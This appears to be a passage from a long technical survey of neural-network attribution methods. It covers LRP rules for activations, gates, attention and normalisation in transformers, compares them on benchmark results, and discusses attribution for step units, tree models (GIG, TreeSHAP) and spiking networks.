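Papers on transformers usually call LRP's treatment of activation functions the *identity rule*. The relevance of a unit's output passes unchanged to its pre-activation, and the rule for the weighted sum then divides it among the inputs. Together, these two steps are the basic rule. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) justifies the identity rule on the grounds that an activation function has one input and one output, so the relevance can only go to that input. The same argument applies to a unit that always outputs 1, so it explains why the rule conserves relevance but doesn't show that the scores make sense.

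As Ancona and colleagues showed, one can apply the rule by running backpropagation with g(z)/z in place of the derivative. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that software does this automatically if one replaces g(z) with

ẑ = z · [g(z)/z]

where the software treats the square bracket as a constant during the backward pass. The output does not change, since ẑ = g(z). If s is the backward signal that arrives at ẑ, the unit's relevance is g(z)·s. The signal that reaches z is [g(z)/z]·s, and multiplying it by z gives g(z)·s again, so no relevance appears or disappears. For GELU the bracket is simply Φ(z), and for SiLU it is σ(z), so there is no division and no need for the stabilising constant ε. Arras and colleagues also found this approach faster than a library that computes the relevance of each layer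 explicitly, by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

What the change removes is one half of the product rule. The derivative of SiLU is

g′(z) = σ(z) + z·σ′(z)

At z = −2, the first term of g′(z) is 0.119 and the second is −0.210. Using both gives the unit a relevance of z·g′(z) = 0.182, although its output is −0.238. Using only the first gives a relevance equal to the output. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) calls the first term the effective transformation and the second the operator variation, and drops the second because it can amplify small, unstable changes in the input.

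The second term is also the only one that reflects the dip. With the gate σ(z) held constant, the backward pass treats the unit as a straight line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Such a line is monotonic, so the rule achieves conservation by replacing the SiLU unit with one that has no dip. This is why LRP gives the first input of the example a positive score. Chormai and colleagues' condition that g preserve the sign of z keeps this slope positive.

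### Gates and products

When a network multiplies two computed values, x and y, gradient times input gives each of them the whole product. The total is then 2xy, twice the output. There are two common ways to avoid the doubling:

- The *signal-take-all rule* treats one factor as a gate and the other as a signal, and gives everything to the signal. In software, one treats the gate as a constant.
- The *half rule* gives each factor half of the relevance. In software, one replaces xy with 0.5·xy + [0.5·xy], where the bracket is again a constant.

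Shapley values and IG, both with a zero baseline, also split a product equally between its two factors. This somewhat supports the half rule, though removing either factor would eliminate the whole product, not half of it.

Arras and co-workers first used signal-take-all in 2017, for recurrent networks such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and multiplies its stored values by gates, which are sigmoid units with outputs between 0 and 1. The sigmoid fails the condition g(0) = 0, but this does no harm because signal-take-all passes no relevance to the gates. As a result, a word gets no relevance for opening or closing a gate. If "not" affects a sentiment classifier only by shutting off the value that "good" produced, "not" gets a score of zero.

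The half rule sends relevance to the gate, and for a sigmoid gate that can be worse than sending none. Suppose the example unit is a sigmoid gate that receives input B and multiplies a value of 4. The gate outputs 0.119, so the product is 0.477. The gate receives half of this, 0.238, which the identity rule splits into −0.119 for the first input and 0.358 for the second. Both signs are wrong, because the first input helps to open the gate and the second closes it.

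Most current language models use a different kind of gate, the SwiGLU unit, in their feed-forward layers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes this unit as two pathways. One computes an "up" value u, the other computes a gate pre-activation s, and the unit outputs u·SiLU(s). With u = 3 and s = 2, the output is 5.285. Gradient times input gives 5.285 to the up value and 6.545 to the gate, which adds up to more than twice the output. The half rule and the identity rule together give 2.642 to each. The half rule suits SwiGLU better than it suits an LSTM because SiLU(0) = 0. When s is zero, the output is also zero, so the rule does not credit the gate's inputs with output they had no part in producing, as it did with the sigmoid gate. SiLU's dip remains, as does the uncertainty about signs when s is negative.

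SiLU is itself a product, z·σ(z), but it doesn't need the half rule because both factors depend on the same z. However one splits the relevance between them, all of it returns to z.

Jantsch and colleagues make the rule for SwiGLU adjustable by giving the up pathway a weight μ_up and the gate pathway a weight μ_gate, with μ_up + μ_gate = 1. Equal weights correspond to the half rule, and μ_up = 1 corresponds to signal-take-all. (Their printed formula for the gate pathway seems to leave out the factor u, unless one symbol means different things in the two formulas.) Any such pair preserves the total, so conservation doesn't determine which pair to use.

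The same rules are also used beyond transformers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) credits the identity rule, and partly the half rule, to MambaLRP, a version of LRP that Rezaei Jafari, Eberle, Montavon and Müller built in 2024 for selective state space models. These models process text without attention but rely heavily on multiplicative gates.

### Attention: hold the weights fixed or go through them

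In an attention layer, each token of the text (a word or part of one) produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, suitably scaled, is an attention score x. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1,

Aⱼ = e^(xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(xₖ)

and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ AⱼVⱼ. The input therefore affects the output twice, through the values and through the weights.

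In 2022, Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed holding the attention weights Aⱼ constant. The layer then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, so the basic rule applies and relevance is conserved. In effect, this is signal-take-all with the attention weight as the gate.

Achtibat and colleagues object that it leaves the queries and keys without any relevance. Their method, AttnLRP, applies the half rule to each product AⱼVⱼ, so half of the relevance goes to the attention weights. It passes that half through the softmax with

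Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where R′ is the relevance of the weights and R that of the scores. It then applies the half rule again to the query–key product.

Suppose a token attends to two others with attention scores of 2 and 0, and their values are the single numbers 3 and −1. The weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 2.523.

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Attention score 1 | Attention score 2 | Total |
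|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held fixed | 2.642 | −0.119 | 0 | 0 | 2.523 |
| AttnLRP | 1.321 | −0.060 | 0.420 | 0 | 1.682 |

If both attention scores were zero, the weights would be equal and the output would be 1. The query and keys therefore raised the output by 1.523. Holding the weights fixed attributes none of this increase to the query and keys, and AttnLRP attributes part of it to them.

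AttnLRP loses a third of the total. Achtibat and colleagues consider this loss legitimate because softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N when all the scores are zero. No attention score accounts for that part of the output, so they assign it to an imaginary bias. They contrast this with the approach of Ali and colleagues, who require conservation. The argument for the imaginary bias resembles the reason for subtracting g(0) from a sigmoid, and a softmax over two tokens is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. But Achtibat and colleagues apply the identity rule to every function with a single input and output, which would include a sigmoid, even though their argument about softmax seems to apply to it too.

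The imaginary bias also absorbs more relevance than the 1/N argument accounts for. Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as gradient times input for that step, so it has the same weakness as gradients when the softmax saturates. If the first attention score rises from 2 to 10, its weight is almost exactly 1 and the output is almost 3. Equal attention would still give an output of 1, so the query and keys now account for about 2. The rule gives the first attention score a relevance of just 0.0009, and this shrinks towards zero as the token attends more strongly to another.

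Older ways of applying LRP to attention tried to make the softmax step conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues report that most of them can become numerically unstable, and that some also break conservation at the step that multiplies the attention weights by the values.

The method of Jantsch and colleagues includes the two main approaches as special cases. It borrows AttnLRP's softmax rule and assigns weights μ_Q, μ_K and μ_V to the query, key and value pathways. The weights must sum to 1 but are otherwise a free choice, as with SwiGLU. Setting μ_V = 1 amounts to holding attention fixed, while setting μ_V = ½ and μ_Q = μ_K = ¼ matches AttnLRP's repeated halving.

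### Normalisation layers

Transformers normalise the vector of each token before or after the main steps of a layer. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, divides each value by the root mean square of the vector:

yⱼ = xⱼ / √(mean of x² + ε)

The learned scale that follows is an ordinary linear step. The ε here is a small constant inside the network, not the ε in LRP. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean before dividing by the standard deviation.

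Doubling every input to a normalisation layer such as RMSNorm leaves its output practically unchanged. Gradient times input fails on such a layer because its scores sum to the rate at which the output grows when all the inputs grow in proportion, and that rate is almost zero. For the vector (3, 1), RMSNorm's first output is 1.342, and gradient times input gives scores of 0.134 and −0.134, which sum to zero. Achtibat and colleagues, citing Ali and colleagues, put the loss of relevance at 99% for common settings, but their formula gives a larger loss, with only about a millionth of the relevance remaining when the variance is 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

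Ali and colleagues fix this by holding the denominator constant, which makes the layer linear. In the example, the first input then gets the full 1.342 and the second gets zero. This is nearly right, but it leaves out the second input's small effect on the denominator. Removing that input would shrink the denominator and raise the output to 1.414.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition, with the zero vector as the reference point. The derivation works because, at zero, each output depends only on its own input, which therefore receives all the relevance. But the expansion at zero approximates the layer poorly. Its slope is 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶, whereas the denominator in the example gives a slope of about 0.45. The rule's results support it better than this derivation does, and the derivation illustrates Sixt and Landgraf's complaint that deep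 Taylor decomposition can justify too much.

Older image classifiers often contain local response normalisation, which divides each value by (k + c·S)^q, where S is the sum of squares over neighbouring feature maps at the same position. The constant k keeps the output from being quite independent of scale, so gradient times input does not always cancel. Its scores add up to the output times

1 − 2q · cS/(k + cS)

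With the usual q = 0.75, this factor falls from 1 when the neighbours are small to −0.5 when they are large, so the total can have the opposite sign to the output. Holding the denominator constant avoids this here too, but it again ignores how neighbours suppress each other.

Batch normalisation is much easier, provided that training is over. During training it uses statistics of the current batch, so each image's output depends on the other images. Afterwards the mean μ and standard deviation s are stored constants, and the layer computes

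y = a·(z − μ)/s + d

with a learned scale a and shift d. This is a linear step, and one can merge it with the preceding layer by replacing the weights w with aw/s and the bias b with a(b − μ)/s + d. If the normalisation comes after the activation function, one can merge it into the next layer instead. This is exact except at image borders where a convolution pads with zeros.

Merging the layers makes no difference for the basic LRP rule, but it can reverse the heatmap for rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose the example unit is followed by a batch normalisation with a = −1, s = 1 and no shifts, so that input B gives y = 2. After merging, the contributions are −1 and 3, and the α-β rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives all of the relevance to the second input, which raised y. Without merging, the rule first passes the relevance of 2 to z = −2 and then divides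 it among the positive contributions to z. The only positive contribution comes from the first input, so that input gets all of the relevance even though it lowered y. The network behaves identically in both cases, so anyone who uses such a rule should merge the layers first.

### What recent experiments vary

Testing whether the identity rule handles GELU or SiLU well would require switching only between g(z)/z and the derivative g′(z), with all other rules fixed. The main comparisons in the recent papers do not isolate this switch, and the table shows what changes in each.

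| Comparison | Activation rule | Attention | Normalisation | Also changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues: AttnLRP against LRP with fixed attention | same | changes | same | other products |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues: RelP against plain gradients | changes | same | changes | gates, in some models |
| Wróbel and colleagues: DAVE against gradient × input | changes | changes | changes | averaging over altered images |
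| Jantsch and colleagues: target propagation against gradient × input | changes | changes | changes | gates |

#### Subject–verb agreement

Arras and colleagues tested heatmaps on about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which a language model must choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The heatmap explains the difference between the class scores of the two verb forms, and it should highlight the subject because the subject determines the correct form. The figures below give the share of correctly predicted sentences in which one of the two tokens with the highest heatmap scores belongs to the subject. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, while Llama uses SwiGLU.

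| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP, attention fixed | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient (size only) | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Larger models from the same three families gave similar results. The two versions of LRP share the identity rule, so the gap between them comes from how they treat products and softmax. AttnLRP does better on BERT and Llama, while fixed attention does better on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why. Llama's gates cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT has none.

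ALTI-Logit holds attention and normalisation statistics fixed, as LRP does, but does not trace a feed-forward block's output back to the tokens. It therefore needs no rule for GELU, yet it was the best method on GPT-2. This suggests that passing relevance through GELU is not essential, at least for this task, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of GELU because the two methods also combine layers differently.

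Gradient times input did little better than chance on Llama and slightly worse on GPT-2. LRP did much better, which could be due to its activation rule or to how it handles normalisation. Normalisation alone would ruin gradient times input.

One measure in the benchmark does concern signs, counting a token as correct if its score is positive inside the subject and zero or negative outside it. LRP and AttnLRP scored between 0.23 and 0.45 on it, below the 0.50 of random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that one should not expect the sign to switch between the subject and the other words. That is reasonable, but it means the benchmark cannot show whether the signs are right, which is where non-monotonic units cause problems.

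#### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored internal components instead of input tokens. Their reference is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output for an altered prompt and measures how the prediction changes. Activation patching is slow because every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the result by multiplying the change in the component's output by the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in this product with the backward signal from LRP.

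The task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to". The altered prompt swaps the two names. The experiment measured how well each estimate correlated with activation patching across 100 pairs of prompts.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs: gradient | Feed-forward outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
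| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

On GPT-2 and Pythia, this comparison comes closer than the others to testing the identity rule. RelP used no special rule for attention there, and its rule for linear layers is the same as the gradient's, so the two methods differed only in how they treated GELU and layer normalisation. The improvement is large for feed-forward outputs, but the experiment does not show which of the two changes produced it. Normalisation may well be the cause. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, had earlier said it was why attribution patching failed on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. RelP also raised the correlation on the residual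 stream, from 0.753 to 0.968 on GPT-2 small.

Qwen2 and Gemma 2 have gated layers, for which RelP used the half rule. Whether the half rule or the gradient is more accurate there depends on the size of the change. If patching shrinks both factors of a product to zero, the half rule predicts the drop exactly and the gradient predicts twice the drop. If both factors change only slightly, the gradient is right and the half rule predicts half the change in the product. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of an estimate, so it would reveal such errors only where they vary between components.

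In another experiment, on Pythia-70M, RelP identified groups of internal features responsible for subject–verb agreement about as faithfully as IG with ten steps, and it needed only one backward pass. This result is not evidence about GELU in particular, because the two methods handle every non-linear step of the network differently.

#### DAVE and layer-wise target propagation

DAVE explains vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. It holds the GELU gates, the attention weights and the normalisation statistics constant, so its core is close to LRP with fixed attention. It then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated, shifted, mirrored and noisy copies of the image, which suppresses the grid pattern that patches tend to leave in heatmaps.

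Wróbel and colleagues arranged images of four different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measured what share of the positive score for one class fell in the correct cell, where chance is 25%. On the vision transformer DeiT-III, gradient times input reached 30.0%, AttnLRP 53.8% and DAVE 65.8%. On the standard ViT-B, they reached 32.7%, 58.4% and 60.2%. DAVE's averaging alone could account for its lead over AttnLRP. However, SmoothGrad also averages gradients and did about as badly as gradient times input in the same tests, so averaging does not fix a heatmap whose backward pass is poor. DAVE holds three kinds of quantity constant at once, and the scores do not separate their effects.

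Jantsch and colleagues tested their target propagation mainly on language models with SwiGLU layers. They measured how much probability the correct answer kept when they blanked out the highest-scoring tokens, and again when they kept only those tokens. A good heatmap gives a low number in the first test and a high one in the second, so a larger difference is better. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of factual statements, the difference was 28.1 points for target propagation, 14.6 for IG, 8.7 for gradient times input and 8.6 for random scores. On film reviews it was 30.2 for target propagation and 1.7 for gradient times input.

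Simple attention weights were a stronger baseline than any gradient method. The average attention weight scored 72.4 points on questions about a text passage, against 74.8 for target propagation. The comparison omits AttnLRP, whose softmax rule target propagation borrows, so it does not show whether adjustable pathway weights improve on AttnLRP's fixed weights of one half and one quarter.

The study also includes GPT-2 Large, which has GELU units and no separate gates. This tests whether the method carries over from SwiGLU to an older design. It cannot isolate the effect of the activation function, because GPT-2 Large also differs from Llama in size, training data and type of normalisation. Isolating that effect would require changing only the backward rule for GELU within GPT-2 Large.

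## Which methods still work when units jump between values?

A transformer's class score changes continuously with the input, but other models contain jumps. Units in a spiking network either send a pulse or send nothing, units in a binarised network output one of two values, and a decision tree's prediction can switch when an input crosses a threshold.

Suppose the example unit, with weights (1, −0.5), outputs 1 if z is above 1 and 0 otherwise. Input A, (2, 1), gives z = 1.5 and an output of 1, while the baseline (0, 0) gives an output of 0. The output jumps two-thirds of the way along the straight line from the baseline to A. As with any step unit, sensitivity analysis, gradient times input and IG all give both of A's values a score of zero, so IG's scores account for none of the rise from 0 to 1.

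SmoothGrad also fails, because it averages gradients that are all zero. But the average output over noisy copies of the input does change smoothly. With noise of σ = 0.5, the gradient of this average at A is about (0.48, −0.24). The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average for a ReLU network, but not for a step unit. Averaging f(x + ε)·ε/σ² over many random draws of the noise ε estimates the gradient of the average without computing any derivatives.

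### Replacing the jump with a slope

The simplest substitute for the step is a sigmoid, σ(k(z − 1)), which gets closer to the step as k grows. Surrogate gradients, a common way to train spiking networks, keep the step in the forward pass and use an invented slope only in the backward pass. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, use a triangle:

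slope = β · max(0, 1 − |z − θ|/θ)

Here θ is the threshold, and β is set to 0.3 to keep gradients from exploding during training. The straight-through estimator, which is common for binarised and quantised networks, uses a slope of 1 in its simplest form. The table applies these slopes to input A with θ = 1.

| Slope used | Gradient at A | IG from zero | Sum of IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| True step | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0 |
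| Sigmoid, k = 1 | 0.235; −0.118 | 0.471; −0.118 | 0.354 |
| Sigmoid, k = 10 | 0.066; −0.033 | 1.324; −0.331 | 0.993 |
| Sigmoid, k = 100 | practically 0 | 1.333; −0.333 | 1.000 |
| Triangle, β = 0.3 | 0.150; −0.075 | 0.350; −0.088 | 0.263 |
| Straight-through | 1; −0.5 | 2; −0.5 | 1.5 |

As the sigmoid gets steeper, the IG scores settle at 1.33 and −0.33, but the gradient at A approaches zero because A no longer lies on the steep part. A steep sigmoid therefore works for IG but not for sensitivity analysis, though it makes the IG integral harder to approximate. With k = 1,000, nearly all of the rise happens within about 0.5% of the path, so 100 evenly spaced points could miss most of it.

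The triangle's IG scores sum to only 0.263 because the area under the triangle is 0.3, and it would have to be 1 to account for a jump of 1. This shortfall does little harm in training, where each update mainly needs a useful direction. In a heatmap, the shortfall distorts the balance between inputs, because a signal that passes through three step units shrinks much more than a signal that passes through one.

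Whether such a heatmap explains the real model depends on where the substitute is used. With a sigmoid in both the forward and backward passes, IG explains a slightly different model, as β-smoothing does. For k = 1, the sigmoid outputs 0.62 at A instead of 1, and 0.27 at the baseline instead of 0. With a surrogate only in the backward pass, the model's predictions stay the same, but the heatmap is harder to interpret. In a deep network, the surrogate's slopes depend on real activations that jump, so the resulting gradient is generally not the derivative of the real network or of its smooth version.

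The size of the jumps matters too. If a network rounds its activations to 8 bits, each rounding step is a staircase with 256 levels. A straight line through the staircase is never off by more than half a level, or about 0.2% of the range, so the straight-through estimator is a reasonable substitute. For a unit with only two levels, the line can be off by half the range. Rounding only the *weights* creates no jumps, because the class score of a ReLU network with 8-bit weights is still a continuous function of the pixels.

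Baehrens and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2010 that doesn't require access to the model's units. They label a set of data points with the model's own predictions and estimate the probability of class c at a point x with a Parzen window, which gives nearby points more weight:

p(c | x) = Σ_{i labelled c} K(x − xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

K is a bell-shaped curve whose width is chosen so that the estimate agrees with the model as often as possible. The heatmap is the gradient of p. It exists for any classifier, but it depends on the data points as well as the model. If the only two points are A, which the step unit labels 1, and B = (1, 6), which it labels 0, the gradient is proportional to A − B = (1, −5) everywhere. The unit's weights are (1, −0.5), so the heatmap greatly exaggerates the second input. More points near the boundary would reduce the error, but they are hard to obtain when an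 input has thousands of pixels.

Kim and Panda used surrogate gradients to adapt Grad-CAM to spiking networks, and tested it with a VGG-11 network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. In early layers the heatmaps were nearly uniform, with pixel scores that varied less than those from Kim and Panda's own method. They attribute this to approximation errors that build up as the signal passes back through many surrogate slopes. Low variance does show that a heatmap singles out little, but the higher variance of their own method's heatmaps isn't enough to show that those are right, since random scores can also vary a lot.

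### Assigning credit at the jump

In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) at ZestFinance, a credit-scoring company, extended IG to models that combine decision trees with a neural network. Lenders may use such models, and in the United States they have to give reasons when they reject a loan application. Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) follows the same straight path as IG and splits the change in the output into a continuous part and a set of jumps. Ordinary IG handles the continuous part. Where the path crosses a threshold on a single input, that input gets the whole jump.

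For example, let a model square the sum of a ReLU unit and a one-split tree:

f(x₁, x₂) = (ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂) + T(x₁))²

T is 1 if x₁ > 1 and 0 otherwise. On the path from (0, 0) to A, the output rises continuously from 0 to 0.5625, jumps to 3.0625 when x₁ crosses 1, and then rises continuously to 6.25. IG distributes only the continuous rises, which total 3.75, and gives scores of 5 and −1.25. GIG adds the jump of 2.5 to the score of x₁, so the scores become 7.5 and −1.25, which sum to 6.25.

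Smoothing the jump and letting the smooth version become steeper could justify this for a single input, because the limit is always the height of the jump. But Merrill and colleagues point out that with several inputs, different smooth versions of the same jump can lead to different scores.

To see why, let R(u) be a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from −½ to ½, and let C(u) be u limited to the range from −1 to 1. As k grows, both of these functions approach T wherever x₁ ≠ 1:

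- R(k(x₁ − 1))
- R(k(x₁ − 1) + C(k(x₂ − 1)))

On the path from (0, 0) to (2, 2), IG gives scores of (1, 0) for the first function and (½, ½) for the second, no matter how large k is. IG gives x₂ half the credit in the second case, even though T doesn't depend on x₂, because the second function varies with x₂ where the path crosses the jump.

Merrill and colleagues exclude such approximations with axioms. An input must score zero if it never affects the output or has the same value at both ends of the path. The scores must satisfy completeness, depend only on how the model behaves near the path, and change sign if the two ends are swapped. They argue that GIG is the only method that satisfies these axioms, along with linearity and symmetry conditions, for models whose jumps lie at thresholds on individual inputs. If the path crosses several thresholds at the same point, GIG averages over all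 the orders in which the path could have crossed them one at a time.

The proof covers trees but, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge, not step units in a neural network, which apply a threshold to a weighted sum. They suggest informally that credit at a slanted boundary should go in the direction perpendicular to it, but this conflicts with one of their axioms. On a path from (0, 1) to (2, 1), x₂ never changes, so the axiom requires it to score zero. The perpendicular direction for the example unit is (1, −0.5), which would give x₂ a nonzero score.

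The experiments on GIG mostly show that the method runs and gives sensible results. One used boosted trees trained on a two-dimensional classification task with a third input added. GIG gave the extra input no credit when it was noise, some when it mixed noise with the correct label, and all the credit when it was the label itself. Another experiment combined a forest of 100 randomised trees with a neural network to predict forest cover. The ranking of the inputs changed when the models' outputs were rescaled, but there was no correct ranking to compare it with.

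Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, a follow-up from the same company, describe an efficient algorithm for trees. At each split, it checks whether the two ends of the current stretch of path fall on the same side. If they don't, it cuts the stretch at the threshold and follows both branches. The result is a list of the thresholds that the path crosses, with the tree's output on either side. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two ends of the path when it calculates an input's value, so it needs correcting before use.)

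This version of the algorithm does not handle cases where the path crosses several thresholds at the same point. Merrill and colleagues found that this happened at no more than a few crossings in a thousand, but it could be much more common with yes/no inputs. If trees split these at 0.5, every yes/no input that differs between baseline and applicant crosses its threshold halfway along the path. When k inputs cross together, the exact calculation involves up to 2ᵏ combinations.

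### Shapley values and TreeSHAP

The most widely used method for tree ensembles is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018. It calculates Shapley values, which average each input's effect on the output over all orders of adding inputs. A direct calculation for d inputs needs the model's output for all 2ᵈ combinations of present and absent inputs, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to reduce the work to about T·L·D² steps for T trees with L leaves and depth D. For 100 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, that is about 230,000 steps.

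TreeSHAP needs no derivative or path, but it does need a definition of an "absent" input. An absent input can take its value from a baseline or a set of background examples, which makes the result an *interventional* Shapley value. Alternatively, when the tree splits on an absent input, TreeSHAP can follow both branches and weight each by the share of training examples that took it.

Ward and colleagues show that interventional Shapley values also average over paths. With n inputs there are n! paths, each changing one input at a time. The choice between GIG and TreeSHAP therefore depends partly on which paths seem more reasonable. The table compares the two methods on a tree that outputs 1 if x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1, and 0 otherwise, for the input (2, 3).

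| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| GIG, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| GIG after replacing x₁ with its square | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TreeSHAP with training shares, even splits | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The scores in the last row sum to 0.75 because the average output over the training examples is 0.25. GIG gives all the credit to x₁ because the output doesn't change when x₂ crosses its threshold and jumps only when x₁ later crosses its own. Squaring x₁ doesn't change any prediction, because the threshold remains 1 and the tree splits the data in the same way. But x₁ now crosses its threshold before x₂, so the credit moves to x₂. Shapley values don't depend on such choices of scale, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge.

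GIG scores can also jump when the prediction doesn't. At (2, 2), the inputs cross their thresholds at the same time and get ½ each, while at (2, 2.01) x₁ gets all the credit. Lenders usually average over many baselines, which makes these jumps smaller.

Merrill and colleagues object that Shapley values depend on an arbitrary definition of an absent input, whereas GIG has no free parameters. But GIG needs a baseline, and its results depend on the scale of each input. Merrill and colleagues also reject the available Shapley methods because these assume independent inputs. Sarpong and Commey explain that absent inputs can either be replaced or be averaged over realistic values given the inputs that are present, and that independence makes the two definitions agree. Someone who deliberately chooses replacement does not need to assume independence.

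A stronger argument for GIG is that its inputs may be more realistic. Changing one input at a time produces combinations the model may not have seen in training, such as one applicant's income with another's debts. Ward and colleagues argue that a straight path usually stays closer to real data, and they found GIG more consistent in experiments with missing values. But a straight path also includes unrealistic points, such as a value halfway between owning and not owning a home.

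### Following activity in spiking networks

A spiking network runs for many time steps. In the common *leaky integrate-and-fire* model, each neuron has a potential u, which plays the part of the pre-activation:

uₜ = λ·uₜ₋₁ + (weighted input spikes) − θ·oₜ₋₁

The neuron sends a spike (o = 1) whenever its potential u exceeds θ, and λ sets how slowly the potential leaks away. With λ = 0.9, θ = 1 and a steady input of 0.6, the potential is 0.6 at the first step and 1.14 at the second, when the neuron fires. The potential drops to 0.63 at the third step, and the neuron fires again at the fourth.

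The basic LRP rule can be applied to step units because it needs no derivative, which seems to fit Bach and colleagues' claim about non-continuous units, but its scores depend on how the unit's threshold is written. For the step unit with a threshold of 1, the rule gives input A scores of 1.33 and −0.33, the same as IG with a very steep sigmoid. If the unit is written with a bias of −1 and a threshold of zero, it behaves identically, but its pre-activation is 0.5 and the rule gives scores of 4 and −1, with −2 for the bias.

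The choice matters most close to the threshold. If the threshold is treated as a bias, the rule may divide by almost zero, which can turn small contributions into huge scores like the earlier 200 and −199. Putting the threshold inside the activation function avoids this because the rule then divides by a number above 1, so scores that large require equally large contributions. Anyone applying LRP to spiking neurons therefore has to state where the threshold goes.

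#### Spike Activation Map

Kim and Panda avoid both gradients and weights. Their Spike Activation Map (SAM) relies on an observation from neuroscience that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. If a neuron fires at time t, its score is

N = Σ exp(−γ(t − t′))

summed over its earlier spikes at times t′. If it doesn't fire at time t, its score is zero. With γ = 0.5, a neuron that also fired one and two steps earlier scores 0.97, while a neuron that fired eight and nine steps earlier scores 0.03. Adding up the scores of all feature maps at each position gives a heatmap for that layer and time step.

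SAM uses only the network's spikes, so it works with any activation function that produces them. It uses nothing from the layers above the one it visualises, so replacing every weight in those layers would change the prediction but not the heatmap. The heatmap shows where the layer is active and is the same whichever class one wants to explain.

Kim and Panda compared SAM with Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary network with the same architecture, using the time step at which the two agreed best. Agreement was better for spiking networks trained directly with surrogate gradients than for those converted from ordinary networks. It also improved with less leak: when λ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the error in layer 4 fell from 0.68 to 0.61, and classification accuracy rose from 47.5% to 56.6%. Because the Grad-CAM heatmaps explain a different network, these errors measure how closely SAM resembles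 Grad-CAM, not whether SAM found what the spiking network used.

They also found that SAM heatmaps changed less than Grad-CAM heatmaps when they attacked the networks with altered images, which they take as a sign of robustness. This may be partly because SAM does not depend on the predicted class, so a changed prediction does not necessarily change the heatmap.

#### Temporal Spike Attribution

*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) introduces Temporal Spike Attribution (TSA). TSA multiplies each neuron's spike score by its outgoing weights, repeats this layer by layer, and finally multiplies by the predicted class probabilities. The resulting attributions can be positive or negative and differ between classes. A second version also scores each time step without a spike, adding −1/B times what a spike would have added, where B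 is the size of the preceding layer.

They tested both versions on an artificial task with two on/off sensors and on recordings from household sensors, from which the network had to recognise activities such as sleeping or having breakfast. They switched active sensors off and inactive ones on, starting with the highest-scoring stretches of input, and measured how well the network still performed. Lower numbers in the table are better.

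| Task and network | TSA, spikes only | TSA with silence | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, one layer | 0.404 | 0.115 | 0.628 |
| Artificial, two layers | 0.809 | 0.426 | 0.762 |
| Artificial, three layers | 0.813 | 0.520 | 0.822 |
| Household, one layer | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.329 |
| Household, two layers | 0.633 | 0.170 | 0.655 |
| Household, three layers | 0.505 | 0.154 | 0.377 |

Using the weights clearly helped only in the one-layer networks. Counting silence helped everywhere, which makes sense because a silent sensor can determine the class. In the artificial task, for example, one of the four classes means that both sensors are off.

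Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled all stretches with a score of exactly zero and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. TSA with silence scored between 0.957 and 1.000, compared with 0.553 to 0.737 for SAM. But TSA with silence gives almost every moment a non-zero score, which leaves little to shuffle and nearly guarantees a high result.

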